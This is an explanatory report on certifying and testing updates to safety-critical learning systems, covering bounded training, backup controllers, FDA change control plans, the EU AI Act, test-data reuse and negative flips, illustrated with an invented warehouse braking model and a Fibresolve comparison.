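In a real network, the method carries the lowest and highest possible values through each layer for every case in a test set. It enlarges the box while keeping the worst-case error within the limit, then checks the finished box. Developers can then use any training method, because projecting its updates back into the box preserves the guarantee.

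The test set is only a sample of the cases the system will meet, so the calculation needs a margin. With *N* independent test cases and an error measure between 0 and 1, the worst-case error on the sample must be no more than

δ − √(ln(1/β) / 2*N*)

for the developer to have confidence 1 − β in the guarantee. With 10,000 images and 95% confidence, the margin is 1.2 percentage points, or 12 times the trucks' miss rate of 0.1%. A margin of 0.1 points would take 1.5 million images, equal to about four years of the fleet's demands. Formulas designed for rare errors need far fewer images, but a certificate based on ordinary accuracy may be of little use when one miss in a thousand matters.

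In the experiments, the guarantee limited how much the models could learn. Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues trained a small network to recognize some handwritten digits, then trained it on others while protecting its accuracy on the first group. With the basic method, its accuracy on the second group was only 20%. Accuracy rose to 73% when the researchers used some data from the second group to decide which weights needed to be able to change. This approach helps only if the developer already has a good idea of what the system will have to learn.

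With larger models, the researchers updated only the last layer. In one test, they used five existing language models to represent text and trained a final layer to detect hate speech. They could guarantee a useful minimum accuracy on the original dataset, though accuracy on the new ones was sometimes slightly lower as a result. But the calculated limits become looser as a network gets deeper, which can leave its early layers with almost no room to change.

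The choice of property also matters, because a certificate for average accuracy would allow a braking model to get worse at detecting crouching people if it improved enough at detecting standing people to offset the loss. A developer who cares about both groups has to certify accuracy for each one separately.

### Certifying a control policy

*SAFEADAPT* (Anisimov, Belardinelli and Wicker, 2026) extends this method to policies that choose actions. It starts with a function that marks an action as unsafe if it could lead to an unsafe state at the next step. It then lists every critical state, meaning one in which at least one action is unsafe, and computes a box of weights within which the policy chooses a safe action in all of these states. It projects each update back into this box.

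The policy gives each action a probability and takes the most probable one. To make sure this action is safe, the method requires the safe actions to have a total probability above *M*/(1 + *M*), where *M* is the largest number of safe actions in any critical state. If *M* is 2, for example, the total must exceed 2/3. At least one safe action then has a probability above 1/3, and every unsafe action is below 1/3, so the policy chooses a safe one.

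Anisimov and colleagues tested the method in simple grid worlds. In Frozen Lake, a policy learned to cross a four-by-four grid without falling into holes, then learned a second layout with the holes in different places. The researchers then measured how safely it still behaved in the first layout, averaging over ten runs.

| Training on the second layout | Critical states with a safe choice | Safe journeys |
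|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 88% | 10% |
| Penalty for changing important weights | 94% | 60% |
| SafeAdapt | 100% | 100% |

All three policies learned to reach the goal in the second layout every time. The first row shows that average scores can mislead. The policy chose safely in 88% of critical states, but only a tenth of its journeys were safe, because a single bad choice on the usual route is enough to cause a fall. In another grid world, where the policy had to avoid poisoned apples, the two methods without a guarantee chose safely in 93% of critical states. All the journeys there were still safe, so a test that counted only accidents would have shown no difference between the methods.

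The guarantee covers only the first layout. In the second, a policy could fall into a new hole without leaving the certified box, just as a certificate for the warehouse's old aisles would not cover its new cold store. The method also needs a complete list of states, which is possible for a small grid but not for everything a camera might record. And it checks only one step ahead, whereas a heavy truck may be unable to stop several steps before it hits anyone.

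### A simple controller as a backup

The Simplex design limits what a learning system can do rather than what it can learn. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues, 2026) describes a version in which a learning controller normally runs the machine while a monitor checks for danger. If the monitor detects danger, a switch hands control to a simpler controller that engineers have verified. The switch must happen while the machine is still within its safe envelope, the set of states from which the simpler controller can prevent harm.

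On a warehouse truck, the simple controller could be a fixed rule that applies the brakes when a laser scanner detects anything too close ahead. Engineers can verify such a rule thoroughly, and it stays the same when the camera model changes. The weak point is the switching rule, which has to define "too close". A truck moving at speed *v*, with a delay *t* before it brakes and a deceleration *a*, needs a stopping distance of

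*d* = *vt* + *v*²/(2*a*).

At 3 meters per second, with a delay of 0.3 seconds and a deceleration of 2 meters per second squared, the truck's stopping distance is 0.9 + 2.25 = 3.15 meters. If a wet floor halves the deceleration, the distance grows to 0.9 + 4.5 = 5.4 meters. A switch set at 3.15 meters would act too late on a wet floor, even if the simple controller behaved as engineers had verified. A switch set at 5.4 meters would work on both floors, but at full speed the truck would brake for any pallet within that distance, and the camera model would seldom be in control.

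The rule also depends on what the monitor can detect. If the monitor shares a camera with the learning model, a scratched lens can hide a person from both. Zheng and colleagues warn that sensor noise and uncertain perception carry over into the description of the world that later checks use. They want components to report explicitly when an observation is unknown or unreliable, so the rest of the system can respond.

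Simplex suits systems in which a simple instrument can detect danger, for example by measuring distance. A request classifier has no obvious equivalent. Blocking every request would be a safe fallback, but the system would still need a way to determine when to switch to it, and if a simple rule could reliably identify dangerous requests, the classifier would be unnecessary.

A backup that overrides unsafe actions may also mask a policy's forgetting instead of preventing it, as Anisimov and colleagues point out. If the scanner stops the truck whenever the camera model misses someone, the accident figures can stay the same while the model gets worse. The company should therefore record how often the scanner takes over and investigate any rise.

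### What aviation and medical regulators accept

In aviation, a fixed model has a clearer path to approval than one that learns in flight. The US Federal Aviation Administration's *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance*, first released in August 2024, distinguishes "learned AI", which is static in use, from "learning AI", which adapts in the environment where it operates. It calls for separate safety methods for the two.

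Developers can establish the safety of learned AI as part of design and validation, according to a passage from the FAA's roadmap quoted in Urban Air Mobility News. The chapter on aircraft certification is about learned AI. *FAA lays out 'roadmap' for AI safety in aircraft*, in Military & Aerospace Electronics, quotes the agency's warning that learning AI may adapt in ways that degrade performance and weaken its original safety profile.

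The roadmap sets out principles and plans but is not a certification standard. The FAA acknowledges that industry lacks a method for assuring the safety of AI, so designers have to develop new methods and coordinate them with the agency. The FAA wants to begin with lower-risk uses and suggests gaining experience with experimental aircraft and small drones.

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) is still writing its rules. In 2025 it proposed specifications for trustworthy AI, but its announcement does not mention learning in flight. Aviación al Día's *EASA publishes its first regulatory proposal on artificial intelligence in aviation* (2025) reports that the proposal covers systems that assist people and systems that collaborate with them, and that EASA plans a second proposal in 2026 to apply the framework to particular areas of aviation. The first proposal includes supervised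 and unsupervised learning. Those terms describe whether developers train a model on labeled or unlabeled examples, so including them does not permit a model to keep learning in flight.

In medicine, the FDA has gone further by authorizing change plans. Afdideh and colleagues find no equivalent pathway in the EU. Even a change within an authorized plan needs controlled validation, so the plan does not let a device learn without restriction.

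### Four questions before a system may learn

A developer can narrow the options by asking four questions:

1. **How fast does the world change?** If it hardly changes, a locked model may be enough. If it changes more slowly than the developer can prepare and test a release, scheduled retraining can keep up.
2. **How soon does anyone learn the true outcome?** If the answer comes late or never, the system has no reliable signal to learn from, and the developer should rule out learning in service.
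3. **How bad is one miss?** If a miss can kill or seriously injure someone, unrestricted learning is out. Bounded learning needs a guarantee that covers the relevant danger, and preferably an independent backup too.
4. **Can the developer undo the change?** If the earlier version is not available, or the system may cause lasting effects before anyone can restore it, a person should approve each change before it takes effect.

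In the warehouse, clothing, shelving and goods change over months, and the company usually knows in advance. A reviewer can label a recorded stop within a day or two, but a miss leaves no brake command in the log, so the company would have to review samples of ordinary footage to find misses. If the company has kept the old weights, it can restore them to all 200 trucks, but a single miss before then could injure or kill somebody.

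These answers point to monthly retraining, with a test before each release and no learning from live data on the trucks. Sites could still choose a threshold within the tested range of 0.4 to 0.5, if they can tolerate more false alarms at the lower end. A fixed scanner rule would catch some of what the camera misses between releases. If the cold store has to open before the company has tested a version for it, the trucks there should run slowly enough for the driver and the scanner to prevent a collision without the camera.

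## Writing the change plan before making the change

A company that retrains its braking model every month has to decide each time whether the new version is good enough to release. Those decisions are more reliable if the company settles the standard in advance. A change plan is a document in which a developer specifies, before making a change, what may change, how to test it and what result it must reach.

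Developers set the required results, called acceptance criteria, before testing because a team that chooses its measure afterwards can often find a reason to release a model that is no better than the old one. Suppose a retrained braking model has not improved, and testers compare it with the old one on ten independent measures. If each measure has a 5% chance of showing an improvement by luck, the chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%. A poor model can also pass by luck if the team keeps retraining and retesting it.

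Even an honest team can easily explain away a small loss if it has spent weeks on the new version by the time the results arrive. In the sepsis experiment by Afdideh and colleagues, the contaminated version's loss of 2.1 percentage points might have looked tolerable if the researchers had not already set the limit at 1.5.

If the criteria turn out to be wrong, the developer can correct them for the next version and record why, but should not relax them to pass a version that has already failed.

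### The American medical model

The most developed scheme is the FDA's predetermined change control plan (PCCP), for which Congress passed specific rules in December 2022. A manufacturer submits the plan with the device, and the agency reviews both. If the FDA authorizes them, the manufacturer can make the listed changes without applying again, as long as it follows the plan. FDA's *Final Guidance* (2025), a webinar for industry, describes the plan as optional, so a manufacturer can still apply for each significant change separately.

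*Predetermined Change Control Plans* (Carvalho, Mascarenhas and colleagues, 2025) reports that by the end of 2024 the FDA had approved 1,678 devices of all kinds through premarket approval, its strictest route. Manufacturers had filed 53,315 separate applications, called supplements, for changes to those devices, or about 32 per device. Most AI devices take a lighter route called 510(k), in which the manufacturer shows that a device is substantially equivalent to one already on the market, so a change plan may eliminate fewer applications for them.

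The FDA reissued its guidance on these plans in August 2025, eight months after the first final edition. *RA/QA News Roll* (The FDA Group, 2025) reports that the FDA removed references to Biden-era AI policy. The December 2024 edition had taken its definition of AI from a Biden executive order and cited the White House's Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights. The recommendations for the plan itself appear unchanged. *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices* (Brown and Szewczyk, 2025), which summarizes the August edition, describes the same three parts, decision flowchart and six sets of examples.

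### What the plan allows to change

The plan begins with a description of modifications, which lists each intended change and the reason for it. The FDA recommends keeping the plan to a limited number of specific changes that the manufacturer can test. The changes may improve measured performance, add sources of input such as a new make of scanner, or adapt the device to a particular group of the patients it already serves. Every change must keep the device within its intended use.

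One of the agency's hypothetical examples is a program that helps doctors assess photographs of skin lesions. Its plan allows the manufacturer to add smartphones and tablets whose cameras meet a minimum specification. Two new phones that meet the specification fall within the plan, but a thermal camera does not, because the manufacturer did not include that technology in the plan. A version for patients to use at home is also outside the plan, even if it analyzes the images in the same way, because patients would be using it without a doctor and nobody had assessed the risks of that.

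### How to make and test each change

The modification protocol sets out the method for each change, in four parts. One part, data management, covers where new data will come from and how the manufacturer will establish the right answer for each case, for instance by having several clinicians examine it. It also covers how to keep test data away from the developers. Using the same test set repeatedly can weaken this separation, because developers learn something about the test cases from each set of results. The FDA therefore asks how the manufacturer will prevent bias from repeated use.

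The retraining part lists which components may change and what triggers retraining, such as a set amount of new data, a detected shift in the data or a scheduled date. It also describes how developers will limit overfitting, where a model learns quirks of its training examples that do not apply to new cases.

The performance evaluation part contains the measures, the statistical tests and the acceptance criteria. The FDA wants manufacturers to compare each new version with both the latest version and the original. To see why, suppose the original braking model misses 20 of 20,000 test demands, and the plan allows each release 3 more misses than the one before. After twelve releases, the model could miss 56. If the plan also limits every release to 3 more misses than the original, none can miss more than 23.

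The manufacturer also has to check that improving one result has not made another worse. In the agency's example of an intensive-care monitor, retraining must significantly reduce false alarms while the share of real emergencies detected stays within a stated margin of the original version's.

The update procedures describe how the manufacturer will install the new version, inform users, check security and monitor performance in service. They should also cover whether and when the manufacturer would return to the previous version.

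A traceability table connects these methods to the list of changes. The FDA's sample has a row for each change and a column for each of the four parts, and every cell lists a method and where to find it. Several changes can share a method, but an empty cell means that someone has proposed a change without deciding how to carry out or test part of it.

### Changes that affect one another

The plan also includes an impact assessment, which weighs the benefits and risks of each change alone and of all the changes together. Two changes can be safe separately but unsafe in combination. The warehouse company, for example, may want to retrain its model and also let sites choose a threshold between 0.4 and 0.5. It tested that range only with the current model. If a retrained model gives a crouching person a score of 0.45 instead of 0.55, the system still protects that person at a site using 0.4 but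 not at a site using 0.5. The company therefore has to test each new model at both ends of the range, even if no site has changed its setting.

### When a version fails or a change is outside the plan

If a new version misses its acceptance criteria, the FDA expects the manufacturer to record the failure and not release the change. The manufacturer may test again if an investigation finds that the cause was unrelated to the plan. On the warehouse's test bench, a faulty cable that dropped half the images would justify another test, but a complaint that the test contained too many crouching people would not, since the company chose those cases in advance. A team that wants its version to pass may be tempted to apply this exception too broadly, so it seems sensible for someone outside the team to judge the cause.

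Changes outside the plan, even unexpected improvements, go through the ordinary rules, which may require a new application. In another version of the intensive-care example, the retrained monitor turns out to predict emergencies before they begin. The manufacturer cannot advertise this ability under the existing plan, which contains no method for testing predictions.

A listed change also requires a new application if the manufacturer departs from the agreed method. In the FDA's example, a manufacturer retrains a program that recommends ventilator settings but has to use a different way of establishing the right answers. Although the guidance is not binding, an authorized plan has legal force, and a manufacturer that deviates from it is generally marketing an adulterated and misbranded device. The agency can respond with seizure or an injunction.

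Changing the plan itself will generally require a new application too. Otherwise a manufacturer could lower a pass mark whenever a version failed to reach it.

The law also limits how far planned updates can shift the standard for later products. In a 510(k) application, a manufacturer compares its device with an older one. If the older device had a change plan, the manufacturer must use the version from before any changes made under that plan. It can use an updated version only after the FDA has cleared that version in a later application.

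### Automatic and site-specific updates

A plan can include updates that software installs automatically and updates that differ between hospitals or patients. For automatic updates, the FDA suggests that manufacturers set boundaries on what may change and advises them to consult the agency early because this area is still developing. None of the six sets of examples in the guidance involves an automatic update, so manufacturers have little indication of what the agency would accept.

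If an update will differ between sites, the plan must explain which local conditions justify the difference. In the ventilator example, the manufacturer retrains the model for patients with a particular disorder and installs the new version only at the sites where it applies. The instructions at each site should describe the version in use there. The agency also advises against describing planned changes that a site has not yet received, since staff might think they are already in place.

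### How many devices have a plan

Few manufacturers had adopted change plans by the end of 2024. In *Machine Learning-Enabled Medical Devices Authorized by the US Food and Drug Administration*, Almarie, Gonzalez-Gonzalez and colleagues (2025) examined the public summaries of all 168 AI-enabled devices that the FDA authorized in 2024 and found a plan in 28 (16.7%). Plans were less common in radiology (15 of 125 devices) than in all other specialties (13 of 43). American manufacturers had plans for 17 of their 71 devices, and foreign manufacturers had plans for 11 of 97.

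Carvalho and colleagues give a lower figure of only 15 AI devices with a plan through the end of 2024. The two counts cannot both be right. Almarie and colleagues extracted their data by hand from each device's summary, so their figure seems more reliable. Neither figure is much use for judging the effect of the final guidance, which the FDA issued on December 4, 2024. The median review time was 162 days, so nearly all the manufacturers in the 2024 group must have applied before the guidance appeared.

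Outsiders also have limited means of judging the plans. The FDA recommends that public summaries describe the planned changes, the tests, the required performance and how users will learn of updates. Almarie and colleagues recorded whether a plan existed, but not how much of this information was public. They found that only 49 of the 168 summaries gave both sensitivity (the share of real cases the device detects) and specificity, and only 26 reported the race or ethnicity of the people in the test data. Without such starting figures, a hospital could not tell from the public record whether a later update had made the device worse.

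### The EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act applies to many industries and treats planned changes in much less detail. Before selling a high-risk system, a provider must complete a conformity assessment, which shows that the system meets the Act's requirements. The provider must repeat the assessment after a "substantial modification", which Article 3 defines as a change that the provider did not foresee or plan in the first assessment and that affects the system's compliance or alters its intended purpose. For systems that keep learning after sale, Article 43 exempts changes that the provider determined in advance and documented at the first assessment.

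The Act defines a substantial modification but leaves open how specific a plan must be, so Carvalho and colleagues' criticism that it lacks a clear definition is fair in practice. A regulator might accept "We will retrain the model on new data" as planning the change, or might expect pass marks and test methods like those in an American plan. Article 96 directs the European Commission to write guidelines on the subject. Medical devices must also meet the EU's Medical Device Regulation, under which an update may need a new assessment and certificate.

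The Act deals more directly with one danger of learning in service. Article 15 requires providers of systems that keep learning to eliminate or reduce the risk of what the Act calls feedback loops, in which biased outputs influence later inputs. A hospital program that learns from records altered by its own warnings could create such a loop. Article 13 also requires providers to tell deployers, the organizations that use a system, about any changes the providers determined in advance.

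These duties do not apply yet. An amending law that entered into force in July 2026 postponed the rules for high-risk systems to December 2, 2027, or to August 2, 2028, for AI in products that EU safety law already covers (National Law Review, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, 2026).

### Vehicle software

UN Regulation 156, which the UN Economic Commission for Europe adopted in 2020, governs how carmakers update software. To sell vehicles where the regulation applies, a manufacturer needs a certificate for its software update management system, meaning its procedures for assessing, recording and delivering updates. It must also show that the vehicle can return to the previous version or enter a safe state if an over-the-air update fails.

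Before each update, the manufacturer assesses whether it affects anything covered by the vehicle's type approval, the official permission to sell that model. If the update would make the approval inaccurate, the manufacturer has to return to the approval authority. A software identification number links the approval to the software in the vehicle, so an inspector can check whether the two match.

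The regulation doesn't let manufacturers get a list of future changes approved in advance with fixed pass marks, as an American medical plan does. It also has no special rules for machine learning. A carmaker that retrains an emergency braking model must have a process for deciding whether the change affects its approval, but the performance the new model must reach is set in other rules, such as UN Regulation 152, which contains tests for emergency braking in cars.

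### Planning or monitoring

In *Algorithms on Regulatory Lockdown in Medicine*, published in *Science* in 2019, Babic, Gerke and colleagues at INSEAD and Harvard argued that regulators should focus more on continuous monitoring and risk assessment and less on planning for future algorithm changes. A system's performance can decline when its surroundings change, even without a planned change to the algorithm.

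This objection is serious because a change plan covers only the changes its writers foresaw. Most AI devices authorized in 2024 also had no plan, while monitoring could cover every device in use.

But monitoring is a poor substitute for testing an update, because it detects a problem only after people have been exposed to it. Suppose reviewers check a random tenth of the warehouse fleet's footage, and the company withdraws a version if the reviewers find 3 or more misses in a week. If misses occur independently, the chances are as follows.

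| Version in service | Misses per week, fleet | Expected misses in the sample | Chance of withdrawal in one week |
|---|---|---|---|
| As safe as before | 7 | 0.7 | 3% |
| Twice as many misses | 14 | 1.4 | 17% |
| Five times as many misses | 35 | 3.5 | 68% |

A version that doubled the misses would probably stay in service for several weeks. Monitoring may be even harder in hospitals, because Ansari and colleagues showed in simulations that treatment prompted by an alert can distort measured performance. A test before release can use thousands of recorded cases without exposing anyone to the new version.

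The two approaches are also less opposed than they were in 2019. The FDA now expects a change plan to address monitoring after release. But its guidance leaves room for weak monitoring, since one of its suggested questions is whether the manufacturer has a risk-based monitoring plan and, "if not, why is it not necessary?" A developer whose system faces changing conditions would struggle to justify having no such plan. The sensible course is to test planned updates before release and monitor for unexpected problems afterward.

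### A change plan for the warehouse trucks

The following plan adapts the American model to the invented warehouse company. Its numbers are illustrative, and a real company would need a statistical calculation to set the margins and the size of the test.

| Part | Rule |
|---|---|
| Permitted changes | A: new model weights for all 200 trucks. B: a site's threshold, anywhere from 0.4 to 0.5. |
| Excluded changes | New cameras, changes to the fixed scanner rule or to the speed at which braking becomes active, and any learning on the trucks. Each needs a new plan. |
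| Triggers for retraining | The first day of each month. Sooner if the company orders new clothing or shelving, or if reviewers find two similar misses in a month. |
| Training data | Reviewed footage from every site, mixed with examples from earlier months. Two reviewers label each image and ignore drivers' false-alarm reports. |
| Test data | 20,000 demands from complete shifts, whether or not the truck braked, and ordinary driving footage for counting false alarms. Developers see total scores but not the images. |
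| Pass marks for A | At a threshold of 0.5, no more than 3 misses above the total for the version in service, and no more than 3 above the original's. No more misses of crouching people than the version in service. At 0.4, no more than 10% more false alarms than the original. |
| Pass mark for B | The version in service has passed all the tests for A. The site manager records the new setting and the reason for it. |
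| If a version fails | The safety manager records the result, and the trucks keep their current version. A retest is allowed only if someone outside the development team confirms that the test equipment failed. |
| Stop retraining | After two failed versions in a row, or if a check finds that more than 1% of training labels are wrong. Retraining resumes when the company has found the cause. |
| Withdraw a released version | If reviewers find 3 misses in a week's sample, if the scanner has to stop trucks 25% more often than usual over a week, or if a truck injures anyone. Trucks run at walking pace until they have the previous version back. |
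| Approval | The safety manager signs each release and does not report to the head of development. |

The company has to take its test demands from complete shifts because the brake log doesn't include misses. If the demands came from the log, the version that produced it would appear to have no misses, and a new version could match that score but never beat it. At 5 demands per truck per day, collecting 20,000 demands from complete shifts would take 4,000 truck-days of footage, so the company would probably build the set once and add to it over time.

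Suppose the version in service misses 20 of the 20,000 test demands, including 3 crouching people. A retrained version misses only 16, but 5 of them are crouching. It fails the plan's rule for crouching people, even though it protects more people overall and the two extra misses could be due to chance. If the company thinks the rule is too strict, it can change it before testing next month's version.

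## Testing the new version against the old one

Once the change plan sets the pass marks, the developer can test a retrained version offline, by running it on recorded cases, where its mistakes harm nobody, while the old version stays in service. The old version should go through the same test, because drivers and clinicians have already adapted to its strengths and weaknesses.

### Keeping the test cases unseen

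A developer can mix training and test data without noticing. A truck's camera records many images a second, so one encounter with a pedestrian produces dozens of nearly identical pictures. If the warehouse company shuffles all its images and puts a tenth of them in the test set, most test images will closely match one in the training data. The model can then score well by recognizing scenes from its training data. The company should divide its footage by shift or by site, and a medical developer should divide scans by patient.

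Even a properly separated test set becomes less reliable the more developers use it to choose between versions. Suppose they train ten versions that are exactly as good as the current one, which misses 20 of the plan's 20,000 test demands. The ten results will differ by chance, and if they vary independently, the best version will miss only about 13. The developers choose that version and report a third fewer misses, but it would miss about 20 on the same number of demands from fresh footage.

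The problem gets worse when developers act on the scores. They might notice that versions trained on brighter images do better and brighten the images further. They may then fit a quirk of the test footage without ever seeing a test image. Feng, Pennello and colleagues (2022) warn in *Sequential algorithmic modification with test data reuse* that this feedback can greatly increase the chance of approving a bad update. They propose telling developers only whether a version passed.

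Even if developers learn only whether a version passed or failed, they can use that result to decide what to submit next. Each test can therefore lead to two different next versions, so a year of monthly tests has 2¹² − 1 = 4,095 possible version tests. The usual safeguard, called a Bonferroni correction, divides the permitted risk of a false approval among all of them. To keep the total risk at 5%, each test could have a false-approval risk of only about 1 in 82,000, and few real improvements would pass.

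Feng and colleagues make better use of the same 5% by transferring a version's share of the permitted risk to the next test when that version passes. A company that expected every version to pass could use the whole 5% on the first test and carry it forward after each approval. After the first failure it would have nothing left and would need new test data, so a less confident company would hold some back. In their experiments, methods of this kind kept false approvals within the limit and approved many more good updates than the simple correction did.

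The warehouse plan lets developers see total scores, which reveal more than a pass or fail result would. It would be safer if the safety manager kept the totals private and held back a second test set for occasional use.

Test data also goes out of date. The FDA wants manufacturers to explain how newer data will supplement or replace older data, so that results reflect current patients. Footage from before the reflective jackets arrived would be outdated in the same way. When the company replaces test cases, it has to run the old version on the new cases too, since scores from different test sets are not comparable.

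### How many cases the test needs

Suppose the company wants to show that a version misses fewer than 1 demand in 1,000, and the version gets through the test without a miss. If the miss rate is *p* and the demands are independent, the chance of no misses in *n* demands is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. For 95% confidence, *n* must be large enough that a version with a miss rate of exactly 1 in 1,000 would get through at most 5% of the time:

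0.999ⁿ ≤ 0.05, so *n* ≥ ln 0.05 / ln 0.999 = 2,994.2.

The test therefore needs 2,995 demands. Dividing 3 by the miss rate gives a good approximation, 3,000. If the company allows one miss, it needs about 4,740 demands, and if it allows two, it needs about 6,300.

The 2,995 demands need to be independent. If they are images from only 300 encounters, the real sample may be closer to 300. With no misses, 300 independent demands would only show that the miss rate is below about 1 in 100.

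The zero-miss test is also very strict. A version that misses 1 in 10,000, a tenth of the target rate, would still fail it about a quarter of the time. The version now on the trucks, which misses 1 in 1,000, would fail 95% of the time. The test suits a new system with no track record, but for an update the company mainly needs to know whether the new version is worse than the one it replaces.

The warehouse plan allows a new version up to 3 more misses than the version in service. If the version in service misses 20 of the 20,000 test demands, the new one passes with 23 or fewer misses. Assuming that misses occur independently, the chance of passing depends on the new version's true miss rate.

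| Misses to expect in 20,000 demands | Chance of passing |
|---|---|
| 10 | nearly 100% |
| 20 (no change) | 79% |
| 30 | 11% |
| 40 | under 1% |

The test would almost always stop a version that doubled the misses. But it would reject about one in five versions that were no worse, and pass about one in nine versions with 50% more misses. A larger test set would reduce both error rates. The company can also learn more from the cases it has by looking at which ones each version gets wrong.

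### Counting the disagreements

Suppose the company runs both versions on the same 5,000 recorded demands, and each misses 5. Only one miss is common to both.

| | New version brakes | New version misses |
|---|---|---|
| **Old version brakes** | 4,991 | 4 |
| **Old version misses** | 4 | 1 |

The four cases at the top right are negative flips, which the old version got right and the new one gets wrong. The four at the bottom left are positive flips, where the new version corrects an old mistake.

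McNemar's test is a standard way to compare two sets of yes-or-no results on the same cases. It uses only the 8 demands on which the versions differ, not the 4,992 on which they agree. If neither version is better overall, each disagreement is equally likely to favor either one. The p-value is the chance, under that assumption, of a split at least as uneven as the one observed. Four against four is as even as possible, so *p* = 1. A split of seven to one would give *p* = 0.07, and eight to none would give *p* = 0.008. With 8 disagreements, a result could reach the usual 5% level of significance only if all 8 favored the same version.

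The test therefore finds no evidence that one version misses more people than the other, but it doesn't show that they behave alike. The drivers may know from experience that the old version often misses people behind wire shelving, and slow down there. They have no such habit around people on ladders, whom the new version has started to miss. If drivers stop in time for 90% of familiar misses but only 50% of unfamiliar ones, the old version's 5 misses would lead to 0.5 collisions on average. With the new version, the shared miss would add 0.1 and the four negative flips would add 2, for a total of 2.1, about four times as many, even though the camera's miss rate had not changed.

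The negative flip rate is the number of negative flips divided by the number of test cases, which here is 4 in 5,000, or 0.08%. This figure always looks small for a system that rarely fails. *Measuring and Reducing Model Update Regression in Structured Prediction for NLP* (2022) suggests dividing the negative flip rate by the new version's error rate. Here that gives 80%, meaning the old version would have avoided four of the new version's five misses.

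Negative flips are common even when developers change almost nothing. *Positive-Congruent Training* (Yan, Xiong and colleagues, 2020) compared two image classifiers that had the same design and training data and differed only in their random starting weights. Both were right on 78.3% of test images, yet their answers differed on 10.4%. If half of those differences were losses, replacing one model with the other would introduce new errors on about 5% of images with no gain in accuracy. Even replacing an early network with a far more accurate one changed the answers on about 3% of images from right to wrong.

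### Training a new version to keep old successes

A developer could avoid every negative flip by keeping the old model, so a useful method has to correct the old model's mistakes while preserving its successes. Yan and colleagues tried giving extra weight in training to examples that the old model got right. This helped a little on one set of photographs and made things worse on another.

Their own method, focal distillation, trains the new model to match the old model's scores as well as the correct answers. For each training example it adds a penalty of

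(α + β*c*) × the distance between the two models' scores,

where *c* is 1 if the old model was right and 0 if it was wrong. With β at zero, the new model would copy the old one's mistakes as faithfully as its successes. A larger β makes it stay closest where the old model was right.

In one experiment, the researchers trained two networks of the same design, one after the other. With ordinary training, 644 of every 10,000 test images were negative flips, meaning the old network classified them correctly and the new one did not. Focal distillation, which trains the new network to match the old one's outputs, especially where the old one was right, cut this to 235, but the new network made 18 more errors overall. Averaging the outputs of many separately trained networks reduced the flips to 170 and also produced fewer errors, but the combined model had more than 15 times as many weights. A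 model that large could be too slow for a truck that has to brake within a fraction of a second.

Retraining on a mixture of old and new data causes many negative flips. *Backward Compatibility During Data Updates by Weight Interpolation* (2023) proposes blending the old and new weights, so that a weight of 0.4 in one version and 0.8 in the other might become 0.6. *Mitigating Negative Flips via Margin Preserving Training* (2025) reports that flips are most likely when developers add new categories, because the gap between the scores for the right category and the highest-scoring wrong category tends to shrink. This could happen in a warehouse that taught its model to tell inspection robots from people.

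These methods may be worth trying, but the evidence for them comes mostly from tasks where models make far more mistakes than a safety system should. The classifiers in the focal distillation experiment were wrong about 30% of the time, so it is hard to know how much the method would help a braking model that misses 1 demand in 1,000. But such a model has few enough negative flips for a person to examine. A reviewer can look at all four images, judge how badly each person might have been hurt and check whether the flips have something in common. If all four people are on ladders, the company has found a new weakness that neither the totals nor McNemar's test would reveal.

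### Groups and rare severe cases

Some weaknesses are predictable, and the company should test for them separately. The FDA asks manufacturers which high-risk groups and known difficult situations they will evaluate, and how they will choose the sample size. Ordinary footage often contains too few such cases. If crouching people make up 2% of demands, the warehouse's set of 20,000 demands includes only 400 of them. Even if the new version missed none of the 400, the company could claim only that it misses fewer than about 1 crouching person in 130. To show a miss rate below 1 in 1,000, the company would need 2,995 crouching people, also with no misses, and would have to collect about 150,000 ordinary demands to find that many.

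Staging the cases with dummies would be easier, because a test team can place them behind pallets or in poor light without risk to anyone. But a test set in which half the people are crouching doesn't represent the warehouse. To get the overall miss rate, the company has to calculate the rate for each group and weight the results by how often that group occurs in the warehouse.

Small groups also make strict rules unreliable. Under the warehouse plan, the company rejects a new version if it misses more crouching people than the version in service. If the version in service misses 3, an equally good new version has about a 35% chance of missing 4 or more. With several such rules, the company would reject most of its good versions by chance. It could keep strict rules for the few groups where a miss would do the most harm, and make sure those groups have enough cases.

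A request classifier needs a separate test for deliberate attacks, since people rewrite a blocked request until it gets through. *Robustness-Congruent Adversarial Training for Secure Machine Learning Model Updates* (2024) shows that an update can also cause negative flips in which the new model fails against an attack that the old one withstood. A developer should therefore keep the disguised requests that the old classifier blocked and run them all against the new one, because testing only plain requests will not reveal this loss.

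### Fibresolve version 2

In *Paired Validation of a Multimodal Vision-Transformer System*, published in July 2026, Tahamtani-Omran, Kalra and colleagues report one such test. They compared versions 1 and 2 of Fibresolve, a program that examines chest CT scans for idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a disease that scars the lungs. The FDA authorized version 1 in 2024, along with a change plan. Some of the researchers work for IMVARIA, which makes Fibresolve.

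Version 1 is a model that uses only the scan. Version 2 combines it with a second model that also uses the patient's age, sex and forced vital capacity, the amount of air a person can forcibly breathe out. If any of this information is missing, the software uses version 1. The researchers ran both versions on the same 300 patients, 83 of whom had the disease.

| | Version 1 | Version 2 |
|---|---|---|
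| Patients with the disease correctly flagged (sensitivity) | 34 of 83 (41.0%) | 37 of 83 (44.6%) |
| Patients without it correctly cleared (specificity) | 188 of 217 (86.6%) | 191 of 217 (88.0%) |

The two versions agreed on 290 patients and disagreed on 10. Version 2 was right about 6 more patients overall, so it must have corrected 8 of version 1's errors and made 2 new ones (negative flips). The published confidence intervals imply that one of those 2 errors was a patient with the disease whom only version 1 had flagged.

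The paper reports a McNemar *p* of 1.00, which seems inconsistent with a split of eight to two. The test appears to compare how many patients each version classified as positive, which was 63 for both. Comparing correct answers instead gives *p* = 0.11. Either way, the evidence for an improvement is weak, and Tahamtani-Omran and colleagues accept that the difference is not statistically significant.

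The update also did not improve detection among the patients whom the program was most likely to miss. Both versions detected only 11.8% of cases among people with well-preserved lung function. When the researchers left out three groups of other lung diseases that studies often exclude, version 2 had slightly lower specificity than version 1 (88.0% against 89.0%). They caution that the groups are too small to support conclusions about any one of them.

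The 300 patients were those from the study behind version 1's authorization. Reusing them meant that both versions were tested on the same people, so differences between patients could not distort the comparison. Their diagnoses were also unusually well established, with surgical tissue available for 94.7% of patients. None of the 300 was in the training data.

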